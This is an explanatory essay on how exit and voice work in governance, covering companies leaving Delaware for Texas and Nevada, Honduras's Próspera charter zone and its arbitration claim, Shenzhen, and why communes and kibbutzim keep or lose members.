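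Delaware banned bylaws that made shareholders who sued and lost pay the company's legal costs. Lawyers predicted that companies would leave the state, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21* describes a study that found no exodus, and companies stopped adopting these bylaws even in states that still allowed them.

### Musk's pay and the right to leave

Delaware gained a net four large public companies in 2022 and 2023, according to *DExit*, a study by the economic consultancy Analysis Group. The trend turned after a dispute over Elon Musk's pay. In 2018 Tesla granted Musk a package initially valued at about $56 billion, and a shareholder with nine shares sued, according to Cape Gazette's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Chancery Court's Tesla decision* (2025). In 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, cancelled the package, ruling that Musk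 controlled Tesla and had not shown the package to be "entirely fair", the strictest test that Delaware judges apply.

Tesla moved to Texas that June with 63 per cent of the vote. Musk had about 22 per cent, so many other shareholders must have agreed. They had also approved the pay, and as owners they may have felt more overruled than protected by a judge acting at the request of someone with nine shares.

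The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package in December 2025, eighteen months after Tesla became a Texas company. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the justices disagreed about whether Musk was liable but agreed that cancellation was the wrong remedy, because it would leave him unpaid for years of work that nobody could undo. They awarded the plaintiff $1 and cut the legal fees from $345 million to about $54.5 million, according to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*.

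Meanwhile a case over TripAdvisor's 2023 proposal to move to Nevada had tested whether controlling shareholders could leave Delaware so easily. *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (SMU Corporate Governance Initiative, 2026) reports that the vote passed only because Greg Maffei, the controlling shareholder, had about 43 per cent of the voting power. A Chancery judge ruled in February 2024 that the move might have to pass the entire fairness test, because it would reduce Maffei's exposure to lawsuits, a benefit other shareholders would not share.

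That ruling made exit harder, but it could have served members because the burden fell on the person with power over them. It came close to the binding promise an honest founder would want to make. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling in February 2025. Courts now generally defer to the board, although Vinson & Elkins' *Delaware or Texas* (2025) notes that they will still ask whether a company is moving to avoid existing or threatened litigation, or with a particular deal in mind.

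### Delaware changes its law

Within two weeks of that decision, Delaware's legislators introduced Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). It mainly concerns deals in which a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest, such as a company buying an asset from its own controller. Previously, such a deal escaped the entire fairness test only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. SB 21 requires only one of these approvals, unless the controller is buying out the other shareholders.

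Under the new law, nobody with less than a third of the votes counts as a controller, so Musk, with 22 per cent, would not have been one. The law also makes it harder to challenge a director's independence and narrows shareholders' right to inspect company records, which they use to find out whether they have grounds to sue.

Spotlight Delaware reported that SB 21's sponsor, Bryan Townsend, expected it to "dramatically stem the tide" of companies thinking of leaving. The law firm Potter Anderson, which later defended the bill for the state, says officials stressed the need to safeguard franchise revenue. This is the mechanism Cary described, with the motive stated openly, although supporters also believed that the old rules had produced too much litigation and the change would benefit all shareholders.

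Thomas Drew Rutledge, a Clearway Energy shareholder, challenged the law in a suit over the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder. The law also covered past deals unless someone had sued over them by 17 February 2025, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. Rutledge argued that this wiped out existing claims and that the legislature had taken power from the Court of Chancery. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Corporate Law Reform Fueled by Musk Upheld* (2026) called the ruling a win for founders, insiders and private equity owners.

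Investors' reaction to SB 21 is perhaps the most direct test of whom it served. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest American companies registered elsewhere. Around 18 February 2025, the first trading day after the bill became public, the Delaware shares did 1.4 per cent worse than expected relative to the others, a loss of roughly $700 billion. Companies in which someone held more than 15 per cent of the votes did about 1.5 per cent worse than other Delaware companies. Those with dual-class shares, which give insiders extra votes, did about 2.3 per cent worse than those without.

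Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff, economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates, found no such loss. In *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), they compared the returns of Delaware companies in the S&P 500 with those of the index's other companies, from the bill's introduction to its signing. The returns were statistically indistinguishable, both over the whole period and on the main dates taken together, and dual-class companies did no worse. But Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff describe their analysis as simple and lacking the usual controls, and over five weeks ordinary price movements could easily hide a loss of 1.4 per cent.

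Khoo and Tallarita have the better evidence. Their sample is larger, they control for companies' characteristics, and the losses are greatest where a controller could do the most harm. They also found that actively managed funds cut their holdings of Delaware companies relative to passive funds. But their result is based on a few days of trading. Technology companies are especially likely to have dual-class shares, so bad news for that industry in the same week could have produced a similar pattern. The result did, however, survive several ways of adjusting for risk.

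### Who votes to move

SB 21 did not stop the departures. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, most of them for Texas or Nevada, and five that moved in. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026. The numbers are small beside the 3,579 listed companies of that size with American headquarters. Companies incorporated in Delaware made up 87 per cent of new stock-market listings in the first half of 2026, up from 77 per cent in 2025. They accounted for only 7 per cent by value, because SpaceX, worth $1.77 trillion, chose Texas.

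In six of the twelve companies that left in 2026, the largest shareholder had more than a third of the votes. Two of the six, Samsara and Resolute Holdings, approved the move by written consent, without a meeting. For the other four, Analysis Group's figures allow a rough estimate of how the other shareholders voted.

| Company | Largest shareholder's votes | Votes for the move | Implied support among the rest |
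|---|---|---|---|
| Dream Finders Homes | 84% | 86% | about 13% |
| Voyager Technologies | 62% | 71% | about 24% |
| Liberty Media | 49% | 70% | about 41% |
| Dell Technologies | 78% | 94% | about 73% |

The last column assumes that the largest shareholder voted every share in favour and that the approval figure is a percentage of all possible votes, so it counts people who didn't vote as not supporting the move. Even so, Voyager and Dream Finders probably moved without the active support of most of their other shareholders. Dell's other shareholders seem to have agreed with Michael Dell, and *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas* (Revell, 2026) gives an even higher approval figure of 97 per cent.

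Widely held companies have to persuade more shareholders. At the trucking company ArcBest, where the largest shareholder was the fund manager BlackRock with 15 per cent, 63 per cent voted to move to Texas. ExxonMobil moved there from New Jersey with 71 per cent in favour. Archer Aviation's proposal failed, with 31 per cent in favour. Leaving is about equally cheap for all of these companies, but a proposal that would pass easily at a company with a controlling shareholder can fail when dispersed shareholders decide. They still approve some moves, which suggests that some investors see real advantages in Texas or at least trust the board's judgement.

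Controlling shareholders also seem to matter less than they did at first. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026) found significant or controlling shareholders behind 29 per cent of reincorporations in the second half of 2025, down from 55 per cent in the main voting season earlier that year. Among existing companies proposing a move, 81 per cent cited the legal environment, half cited Delaware's taxes and fees, and only a quarter cited their business operations.

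Share prices give little evidence of whether these moves help or hurt. The SMU group measured reactions to 47 announcements and found an average change of −0.22 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the test could reliably detect only effects of about 1.1 per cent or more, and governance changes typically move prices by 0.2 to 0.5 per cent. The group had also not yet checked many of the announcement dates.

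### Fewer lawsuits in Texas

Texas offers boards protection from derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors. The Delaware suit that undid Musk's pay was of this kind, and the plaintiff owned nine shares. A 2025 Texas law, SB 29, lets public companies reserve such suits for shareholders with a minimum stake of up to 3 per cent. SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Texas Corporate Law* puts 3 per cent of Tesla at about $45 billion of stock.

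In Hirschman's terms, SB 29 restricts voice. A federal court applied it in March 2026, when it dismissed a suit by a holder of 100 shares against the directors of Southwest Airlines (Jones Day, *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims*, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the court reasoned that the loss to the plaintiff was negligible because any money recovered would have gone to the company. That is also why shareholders rarely sue without a lawyer who expects to be paid from the proceeds, and why a rule against small plaintiffs can leave nobody with both the right and the motive to sue.

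Supporters see the threshold as protection for shareholders. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Reforms Show Shareholder Democracy Is Thriving* argues that it keeps out people with no meaningful stake in the company, and notes that Texas courts must still act against fraud and intentional misconduct. Companies have been slow to adopt the threshold. The SMU group could confirm only three adopters among the 49 companies it tracks, though Tesla is one of them.

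In November 2026 Texans voted out the three Republican-appointed judges on the state's business appeals court and elected a Democratic governor, who will choose the lower business court's judges in 2028. Companies that moved to Texas for friendly courts now depend on voters who may care little about corporate law. Fox notes in Newsday that Texas earns so little from incorporations that its accounts don't list the revenue separately, so its new officials would lose little money by changing course. Delaware would lose a great deal, and its dependence on fees makes its law steadier but also gives its legislators a reason to listen to anyone who can move a company elsewhere.

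## Honduras and its charter cities

A charter city is a new city with its own laws and administration, which it uses to attract residents and investors. Paul Romer, an economist who studied economic growth, popularized the idea in a 2009 talk. He thought that bad rules kept many poor countries poor. Reforming a whole country is slow because the people who profit from the old rules resist. He proposed that a poor country instead set aside empty land, adopt better rules for it and let people decide whether to move there. People, not AI systems, write and apply the rules in all the places described here.

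The land had to be empty so that everyone in the city would have chosen its rules. A second country with trusted courts would act as guarantor and enforce those rules. Romer's favourite example was Hong Kong, where many Chinese people moved to live under British administration.

The guarantor deals with a problem that Tiebout's towns do not have. A government that grants a company good rules today can withdraw them once the company has built a factory it cannot move, so investors stay out unless someone else guarantees the rules. Romer accepted that residents might have no vote at first, since they could leave and newcomers would avoid a badly run city. Critics compared this to colonialism. Romer's plan also relies on exit to replace voice, and leaving is hard for people who may have sold everything to get there.

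### Romer's departure and the 2013 law

Honduras tried the idea first. In 2011, two years after a coup, its Congress changed the constitution to allow "special development regions". Romer was to chair a commission of outsiders that would oversee them, but the government never published the decree appointing its members, so the commission had no legal standing. Romer left the project in September 2012 after learning that officials had signed an agreement with private investors without showing it to the commission.

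A month later the Supreme Court declared the regions unconstitutional. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a critical history of the zones, reports that in December Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, removed the four constitutional judges who had ruled against the regions. In January 2013 Congress amended the constitution again to create "zones of employment and economic development", known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. The implementing law followed in September, and the Supreme Court upheld the scheme in 2014, when Hernández was president.

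A ZEDE could set its own taxes, labour rules and security arrangements, and had its own courts. The Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices (CAMP) oversaw the zones. It appointed each zone's chief official, called the technical secretary, and could reject a zone's laws. The executive chose CAMP's members, and Tercera Información describes them as people Hernández trusted completely. Impunity Observer notes that repealing the ZEDE law required a two-thirds vote in Congress.

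Thinly populated areas near the coasts could become zones without a local referendum. According to Próspera ZEDE's website, land qualifies if it has fewer than 35 permanent inhabitants per square kilometre. The test applies to the property joining the zone, so if a company buys an empty hillside beside a crowded village, the villagers don't count towards the limit.

The zones differed considerably from Romer's plan. No foreign government backed their rules, and private companies did much of the work of designing and running them. Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, was the first to open. Its promoter, Honduras Próspera, is a Delaware company led by Erick Brimen and backed by venture capital funds linked to Peter Thiel and Sam Altman. The company says in its *Claimants' Memorial on the Merits* (2025) that it prepared the plan for the zone in 2017 and applied to CAMP, which approved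 the charter in 2018.

### Who sits on Próspera's council

Próspera ZEDE's *Amended and Restated Charter & Bylaws* (posted 2026) gives most power to a council of nine trustees. All but the technical secretary serve seven-year terms, and how they are chosen depends on the zone's population.

| Who chooses | Seats at first | Seats above 6,000 residents per km² |
|---|---|---|
| The promoter | 4 | 4 |
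| Landowners | 2 | 0 |
| Residents | 2 | 4 |
| CAMP approves the technical secretary | 1 | 1, nominated by residents |

Until August 2025, landowners had one vote per square metre. A family with a 200-square-metre plot had 200 votes, while a company with 20 hectares had 200,000. Since then, the council's own rules have determined whether and how landowners vote.

A new law needs six of the nine votes, so the promoter's four trustees can block any new law, even when the zone is as dense as a big city. At that density, residents choose four trustees and nominate the technical secretary. Próspera advertises this as a majority for residents, but their five votes cannot pass a law on their own. Candidates for technical secretary must also first sign an agreement with the promoter to abide by the charter.

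Residents can also recall the trustees they chose and, under certain conditions, amend the charter. Once the zone has more than 10,000 residents, they can repeal rules by referendum. Repealing a newly made rule takes a majority of all eligible votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting against repeal.

Próspera ZEDE lists only seven current council members: the technical secretary, four trustees chosen by the promoter and two chosen by property owners. Both of the residents' seats are vacant. Passing a law still takes six votes, so any two members can now block one.

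There is a reasonable case for starting this way, since a company that pays for the roads needs some assurance that the first hundred settlers won't vote to take over its assets. Próspera says the council initially serves rapid development in line with the promoter's vision, and will later make room for democracy. But the move to a resident-chosen majority depends on average density, which falls when the zone adds empty land. A zone of one square kilometre with 6,500 residents passes the threshold, but adding another square kilometre of empty land would lower its average to 3,250. The zone cannot add land belonging to others without the promoter's consent, so the promoter has considerable influence over when residents gain their extra seats.

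### The agreement, the taxes and the courts

Everyone who joins Próspera signs an Agreement of Coexistence. Frazee's *What is the Agreement of Coexistence?* describes background checks and an annual fee, from $130 for companies and e-residents, who join online and live elsewhere, to $1,300 for people who live in the zone. By signing, members consent to live under the charter and to delegate whatever popular sovereignty the zone's government needs. The council considers applicants' criminal records, their ability to pay and the "reputation and social harmony" of the zone when deciding whom to admit. It can also authorise the promoter to end a member's agreement, so members can be made to leave.

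Próspera taxes only income earned in the zone. A Honduran who recently lived elsewhere in the country pays 10 per cent of anything above $8,000, so someone earning $20,000 owes $1,200. Foreigners pay at most 10 per cent, and the zone's charter lets them negotiate a cap, a tax break or a lump sum, which it doesn't offer to Hondurans who have just moved in. The best terms go to the people who could most easily have gone somewhere else, as in other places that recruit mobile foreigners, such as the United Arab Emirates.

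The zone also has a 5 per cent value-added tax and a 1 per cent tax on land value. Its website lists a cap on total taxation of 7.5 per cent of the zone's GDP, but under the charter this cap takes effect only in 2030 or when the zone has 50,000 residents, whichever comes later.

Workers may do rather well. Employers must pay them 137.5 per cent of the national minimum wage in total, either as wages of 125 per cent plus a tenth of that in benefits, or as wages of 110 per cent plus a quarter of that in benefits. Nine in ten labourers must be Honduran.

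Most disputes go to private arbitration. The default provider, the Próspera Arbitration Center, can hear disputes between residents and cases against the zone's government and officials. The law firm Aceris Law considers this unusual because arbitration can apply even to a contract that never mentions it. A resident who sues the zone may therefore appear before a tribunal that the zone has chosen. The centre also has a stake in the zone's survival because it is a party to the promoter's lawsuit against Honduras, according to ICSID's *Honduras Próspera Inc. et al v. Republic of Honduras*. Parties can agree by contract to use another forum, but a newcomer has less bargaining power to insist on this than a large investor.

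Companies in regulated industries can also choose whose rules to follow. Próspera accepts compliance with the regulations of Honduras or of 35 other countries. A company can also propose its own rules, if the council agrees that they protect people at least as well. A clinic could in principle follow, say, Danish rules while the bank next door follows Singapore's. This could spread good regulation quickly, since a poor country doesn't have to write a drug-safety code from scratch. But the company chooses the rules and its patients or neighbours bear the risk, much as shareholders live with a law that managers picked. Próspera addresses this through liability, with courts able to award triple damages for injuries and pursue a company's owners personally. That would be a strong deterrent if the owners have money and the tribunals are impartial.

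### How many people have joined

Erick Brimen's *Honduras Próspera* counts 483 legal entities in the zone, up 140 per cent in a year, which implies about 200 a year earlier. Companies can register without moving anyone to Roatán, so the count partly measures demand for Próspera's law, just as the number of companies incorporated in Delaware partly measures demand for Delaware's law.

The number of people living there is harder to establish. Brimen reports that total residents rose by 128 per cent in a year, but the total probably includes e-residents. The zone's school has 53 students, which suggests that few families have settled. Romer imagined cities of millions, where everyone would notice unhappy residents leaving. In a settlement this small, losing one large investor may matter more than losing fifty households.

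### Crawfish Rock

Próspera borders Crawfish Rock, a fishing village of English-speaking Black islanders on Roatán's north coast. The villagers live outside the zone, have no vote in it and never signed its agreement, but its growth affects their roads, water supply and land prices. This violates Tiebout's fifth assumption, that services in one community neither help nor harm its neighbours.

Many villagers feared losing their homes because they read the 2013 law as allowing the state to expropriate land for zones. Próspera replies in its *Statements on Key Issues* that it cannot legally expropriate property to expand and that its council has passed a resolution against doing so. Its website adds that it will not accept land the state has taken by eminent domain. Próspera has an interest in keeping these commitments while it is under international scrutiny, but its council can repeal a resolution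 with six votes, and the villagers control none of those votes.

The zone may also benefit the village. It offers jobs that pay more than the minimum wage, and its rules prohibit damage to living coral, which fishing and tourism both depend on. But villagers who think this is a bad bargain can't leave without giving up the place where their families live, and they have no say in the zone's government if they stay. Their main way to influence it is to vote in Honduran national elections.

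### Repeal and the $10.7 billion claim

The zones became a central issue in the election of November 2021. Ten days before the vote, Honduras Próspera and the outgoing government amended an agreement that promised the company legal stability. Xiomara Castro won after campaigning against the zones and took office on 27 January 2022. The next day Jorge Colindres, whom CAMP had appointed, became Próspera's new technical secretary.

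In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the ZEDE law and remove the zones from the constitution. Honduras Próspera then took the government to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), an arbitration body at the World Bank. The company relied partly on a free-trade agreement between the United States and Central America. The claim is for about $10.7 billion, or roughly $1,000 for every Honduran.

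Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, but this did not end the arbitration already under way. In September 2024 the Supreme Court went further than Congress and declared the whole ZEDE framework unconstitutional from its origin. Próspera carried on, arguing that its rights survive under the constitution's protection against retroactive laws, its stability agreement and investment treaties. The arbitration also continued. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) described the zone as consolidating its hold on territory in Roatán despite the court's rulings.

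Nasry Asfura, whose National Party had created the zones, won the 2025 presidential election. ABC Color's *Honduras formaliza su regreso a organismo de arbitraje de inversiones* (2026) reported in July that the government had ratified its return to ICSID. Mason's *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (2026) reports that membership took effect on 16 August.

The state's conflict with Próspera continued. In September 2026 the zone swore in Alberto Hernández Franks as its "civil prosecutor". Lopez (2026), in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*, reported that the state's chief lawyer, Dagoberto Aspra, had initially considered talks. Instead, Aspra's office filed a criminal complaint against Hernández Franks and Colindres, alleging treason and usurpation of public functions. Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos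 de ZEDE Próspera*, reported the complaint on 21 September, along with plans for the arbitrators to inspect investments in Roatán and La Ceiba in October.

Próspera responded the next day by calling for talks with the state's lawyers and other institutions, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Honduras's anti-corruption council had already asked for talks, on the condition that they respect the Supreme Court's ruling, according to Ortega's *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede* (2026).

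In late September, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) described the zones as still legally void. By the end of October, Tercera Información was reporting a new push to establish zones and protests against it by popular movements. Any new law would have to overcome the 2024 ruling, since the court objected to the framework itself, not only to Próspera's use of it.

### What a stability guarantee protects

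Próspera's residents also get a guarantee against adverse changes in the law, and Honduran history shows why they need one. Between 2011 and 2024, Congress created special zones, the Supreme Court struck them down, Congress removed the judges and tried again, the court approved, Congress repealed the law, and the court annulled it. Someone who moved in and opened a restaurant in 2021 may lose the business despite having broken no rule. Without such a guarantee, few people would invest in a new city, and those who did would demand very high returns.

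But the same guarantee stops later voters from changing the rules. Hondurans elected a government that had promised to end the zones, and its Congress voted unanimously to do so. If the promoter wins its claim, taxpayers who never chose Próspera will pay for that decision. Crawfish Rock loses most from this arrangement, because the national vote is its main way to influence the zone. Unlike an ordinary contract, the guarantee binds people who didn't sign it, and an unpopular government amended it shortly before losing power.

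The harm this does depends on what the guarantee covers. Suppose a company spends $1 million on a clinic and expects $200,000 a year in profit for fifty years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, those profits are worth about $3.65 million. A guarantee that repays the $1 million protects the company from expropriation and still lets voters change course at a tolerable price. Covering the lost profits instead costs more than three times as much, which may make even a very popular reform unaffordable.

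The protection is also weaker for settlers than its name suggests. Próspera warns that the promoter accepts no liability for losses from the repeal or the court ruling, and that these events may excuse it from obligations based on legal stability. The promoter is itself seeking compensation from Honduras for the same events. A restaurant owner whose permit became worthless might recover nothing from the promoter, and would struggle to pay for an international arbitration alone.

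### Shenzhen and the state that could change its mind

Shenzhen, the usual example of a successful zone, had very different politics. In 1980 the Chinese government made it one of four special economic zones, where foreign companies could invest on terms unavailable elsewhere in the country. In 1984 the government opened fourteen more coastal cities to foreign investment. Shenzhen auctioned the right to use a piece of land in 1987, although the constitution still prohibited such transfers. China changed the constitution the following year to allow them, and rules first tried in the zones spread widely.

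The Chinese state created the Shenzhen zone, could close it and decided what to copy from it. It needed no foreign guarantor, because its leaders wanted the experiment to work and investors could see that. Shenzhen therefore had variation and copying, two of Lewontin's conditions for selection, and the officials who did the selecting governed the whole country. Próspera's rules also vary, and it copies regulations from abroad, but the rest of Honduras has little reason to copy from a zone that the country's highest court considers void.

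Millions of migrants chose Shenzhen, which is some evidence that it offered them something better than the countryside did. But officials cared mainly about investment and exports. Migrants could not vote the city's leaders out, and the household registration system kept many of them from using local schools and benefits on the same terms as registered residents. Shenzhen could attract enough workers with higher wages while giving them few rights.

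### When competition for capital disciplines a government

Shenzhen also had the great advantage of being next to Hong Kong. Shantou, another of the original four zones, received similar privileges but grew much less. In *Does Competition for Capital Discipline Governments?* (2005), Hongbin Cai and Daniel Treisman explain why such differences matter. They show that competition for mobile capital makes every government treat it well if places start out roughly equal. Economists had often assumed that this was true everywhere. If some places have much better ports, schools or natural resources, capital flows to them, and governments elsewhere may give up trying to attract it.

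A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let a place's output be

output = A · g · √k

where A is its natural advantages, k is its capital, and g is 1 under bad government and 1.2 under good government. Two places share 200 units of capital. If capital cannot move, each has 100. If it can, it moves until the last unit earns the same return in both, which makes each place's share proportional to (A · g)². The table gives the output a place gains by switching to good government, assuming that its rival has already done so.

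| Place | Gain if capital cannot move | Gain if capital moves freely |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal places (A = 1) | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Strong place (A = 3) with a weak rival | 6.0 | 8.9 |
| Weak place (A = 1) with a strong rival | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Suppose officials who reform lose the equivalent of 1.8 units of output, perhaps in bribes. Officials in the weak place would reform if capital could not move, because they would gain 2.0. If capital is mobile, they would gain only 1.6, so they do not reform. Most of the capital has gone to the strong place, and good government would bring too little of it back. Competition improves government in the strong place, where the gain from reform rises from 6.0 to 8.9, and worsens it in the weak one.

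This is awkward for charter cities, because Romer meant them for countries that struggle to attract investment. A zone might help by raising A in one small area, for example with a port or with courts that investors trust. The zone could then compete with zones abroad, but the rest of the country would still be in the weak place's position.

Honduras's return to ICSID shows that it still wants to attract capital. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) reports that the government wants to build investors' confidence, and quotes the central bank's president on the value of clear rules. In the simple model above, good government raises output for everyone, so whatever attracts capital also benefits residents. A real zone can also attract capital with low taxes or light regulation, and people outside it, such as the villagers of Crawfish Rock, then bear part of the burden.

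## Kibbutzim and communes that had to keep their members

A commune is a group of mostly unrelated people who choose to live together and share property or work for the sake of an ideal. It usually depends on its members' work and closes if too many of them leave. Historians know when hundreds of American communes opened and closed, and what many of them demanded of members. Economists have similar records for kibbutzim, the Israeli communities that gave every member an equal share of income for most of the twentieth century. Both sets of records cover communities that people ran without AI.

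### Which communes lasted

Most communes are short-lived, but religious ones have tended to last longer. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, cite a study of 143 American communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. Of the religious ones, 63 per cent survived for ten years, against 17 per cent of the secular ones. Richard Sosis found the same pattern among 200 nineteenth-century communes in *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000).

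For their 2003 paper *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Eric Bressler counted the sacrifices that 83 communes required of their members, such as food taboos, giving up possessions and limits on contact with outsiders. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer, but among secular communes the number made no clear difference. Religious communes also required more than twice as many on average, so perhaps too few secular communes were strict enough for a proper test.

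There is less evidence that strictness helps modern communes survive. Bader and colleagues followed 454 communes from a 1995 directory and found that 85 had closed by 2000. 86 per cent of the religious communes survived, compared with 78 per cent of the others, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for size, age, land ownership and other features. Owning all its land multiplied a commune's odds of survival by about 2.5. Charging a fee to join or pooling members' income had no significant effect.

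These results are weaker evidence against strictness than they appear. The directory listed only groups that let members leave, and it omitted monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Christian sect. The analysis also excludes another 96 communes that could not be traced, many of which had probably closed. If strict rules help a commune reach its twentieth year, controlling for age hides part of the rules' effect, because it compares only communes of the same age.

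Bader and colleagues separate survival from success. One Californian commune in their sample closed because someone sold its land, and another because family demands took up key members' time. Neither closure shows that the commune had treated its members badly. A commune can also survive for decades because its members have nowhere else to go.

### Why strict rules might help

*Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) uses free riding to explain how a group could keep members by making their lives harder. Free riding is a problem for any commune or church whose members produce much of what they enjoy together. As *Managing Religious Risk* summarises the argument, half-hearted members make the experience worse for committed ones. Leaders can't easily measure commitment, but they can impose a rule that puts off the half-hearted.

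Suppose seven members of a commune each put in ten hours a week and three put in two, and that everyone's benefit equals the average, 7.6. The commune then requires strange clothes and forbids drinking with outsiders. These rules reduce the benefit to the seven committed members by one point each, because they rarely see outsiders anyway. The other three leave because most of their friends are in town. The average contribution rises to 10, so after the one-point reduction the seven who remain each get 9, up from 7.6.

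An experiment that its designers described for Oxford University Press (2013) supports this. Players divided money between themselves and a group, and the game multiplied whatever they gave to the group. They could choose which group to enter. In the "high sacrifice" groups, a player who kept a dollar received only 55 cents. Free riders tended to avoid these groups, and the players who joined had less reason to keep their money. Leaving a group did not put a player's home or marriage at risk, so screening can work without lock-in.

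Outside the laboratory, the same rules also make it harder to leave. A member who has avoided outsiders for ten years has few friends to go to, and one who gave the commune a farm no longer has it. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki observed that communes that are hard to enter become hard to leave. He also found that members were most likely to stay if many others in the commune loved them. That affection is a benefit of membership, but a person also loses it by leaving, and how long a commune lasts can't show which mattered more.

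Sosis and Bressler found that having strict requirements was associated with longer survival for religious communes but not for secular ones. If the threat of losing property were all that kept communes going, strict requirements should have helped secular communes too, since an atheist who gives up a farm loses as much as a believer does. But believers may think they have more to lose than property. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argued that religious communes can postpone their main reward to the next life, whereas members of a secular commune expect a better life now and can see whether they are getting it. Religious communes may therefore have lasted longer partly because members couldn't check whether the main reward would come.

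### Equal shares and higher wages elsewhere

Young immigrants, mainly socialists from eastern Europe, founded most kibbutzim before Israel became a state in 1948. By 1995 about 120,000 people lived in 268 kibbutzim. Members gave up their private property and pooled their earnings, and each received an equal share whatever their job. They could leave, but they could not take a share of the common property with them.

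Ran Abramitzky's *The Limits of Equality* (2007) interprets this arrangement as insurance. In the early days, malaria could leave half of a kibbutz's workers idle on a given day. The founders were similar in age and training, and none of them knew who would fall ill or turn out to be most productive, so sharing equally protected them all.

Equal sharing is harder to sustain once people know how much they can earn. Productive members can earn more in a city, less productive outsiders would like to join, and everyone has some reason to slack. Kibbutzim dealt with slacking mostly through gossip and disapproval, which work well when a few hundred people eat in the same dining hall. A veteran of Degania, the first kibbutz, recalled that nobody said a word to one shirker, but the atmosphere at dinner made him leave the next morning. Census data show kibbutz members working longer hours than other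 Israelis.

Disapproval works less well on someone who wants to leave anyway. Abramitzky's model explains what can keep productive members from leaving. In an example with invented numbers, half of a kibbutz's members could earn $50,000 a year outside and the other half $30,000. Each produces as much inside as outside, so earnings average $40,000. The houses, factory and swimming pool are worth another $15,000 a year to each member. The table shows a productive member's choices before and after a financial crisis cuts that $15,000 to $6,000.

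| Productive member's choice | Before the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and share equally | $55,000 | $46,000 |
| Leave and forfeit the property | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Leave with a share of the property | $65,000 | $56,000 |

Before the crisis this member stays, because the $15,000 they would forfeit by leaving is more than the $10,000 they would gain in pay. If members could take their share with them, all the productive ones would leave, however rich the kibbutz was. In general, equal sharing keeps productive members only if each member's benefit from the common property is at least half the gap between high and low earnings. Half the gap is $10,000 in this example.

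After the crisis the kibbutz falls below that level. It can still keep its productive members by paying them $50,000 each, which leaves $42,000 for each of the others. These other members get less than before, but $12,000 more than they could earn outside. The model therefore predicts that a poorer kibbutz will become less equal but still share some income.

The founders would have had good reason to accept the forfeiture. If they had kept their property and worked elsewhere, they would have had an even chance of ending up with $65,000 or $45,000. The kibbutz offered a guaranteed $55,000, the same average without the risk. It could provide this insurance only if members who turned out to be lucky could not leave with their share of the property. An honest company founder might likewise gain from a binding promise not to move the company to a state with laxer law.

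Abramitzky compared people's answers in the 1983 and 1995 censuses to see who had moved. Of 1,577 kibbutz members, 343 had left. Those with at least a high-school education were about 10 percentage points more likely to leave. An earlier paper, *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection* (Abramitzky, 2004), reports that people who joined had previously earned about a fifth less than people who stayed outside. Kibbutzim tried to prevent this by requiring applicants to complete a trial of a year or two before members voted on them.

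Kibbutz members were still less likely to leave than other rural Israelis were to move to a city. The threat of forfeiture could explain this, but so could members liking life on the kibbutz.

### The debt crisis

Until the 1980s, kibbutzim guaranteed one another's debts and kept their living standards similar, so comparing rich and poor ones would have revealed little. Many had borrowed heavily to enlarge homes and build factories while high inflation was reducing the real value of their debts. In 1985 the Israeli government acted to stop inflation, and interest rates rose sharply. Some kibbutzim were left with enormous debts, largely because of when they had borrowed. Later regulation ended the mutual guarantee, so each had to live on its own wealth.

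Luck had made some kibbutzim poorer than others, which gave Abramitzky something close to a natural experiment. While all kibbutzim still shared income equally, the poorer ones lost more members. Once kibbutzim were free to set different rules, the richer ones kept more equality. A kibbutz one standard deviation wealthier than average had a 26 per cent chance of keeping full equal sharing, compared with 14 per cent for an average one. Of 216 kibbutzim in one classification, 39 kept full sharing, 64 based part of members' income on their earnings, 110 moved to a "safety net" that let members keep more of what they earned, and three essentially dissolved the partnership.

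Kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main movements were also more likely to stay equal, but ideology alone explained about 6 per cent of the variation in equality, while wealth alone explained about 14 per cent. Members' votes for socialist parties did not predict how many people left.

Luck was probably only part of the explanation, since some financial officers made better decisions than others. Leaving also became more attractive because technology companies were paying high wages by the mid-1990s and Israelis had more ways to insure themselves. These changes affected the whole country, so they can't easily explain why some kibbutzim changed more than others, but they help explain why total membership fell from nearly 125,000 around 1990 to about 115,000 in 2000.

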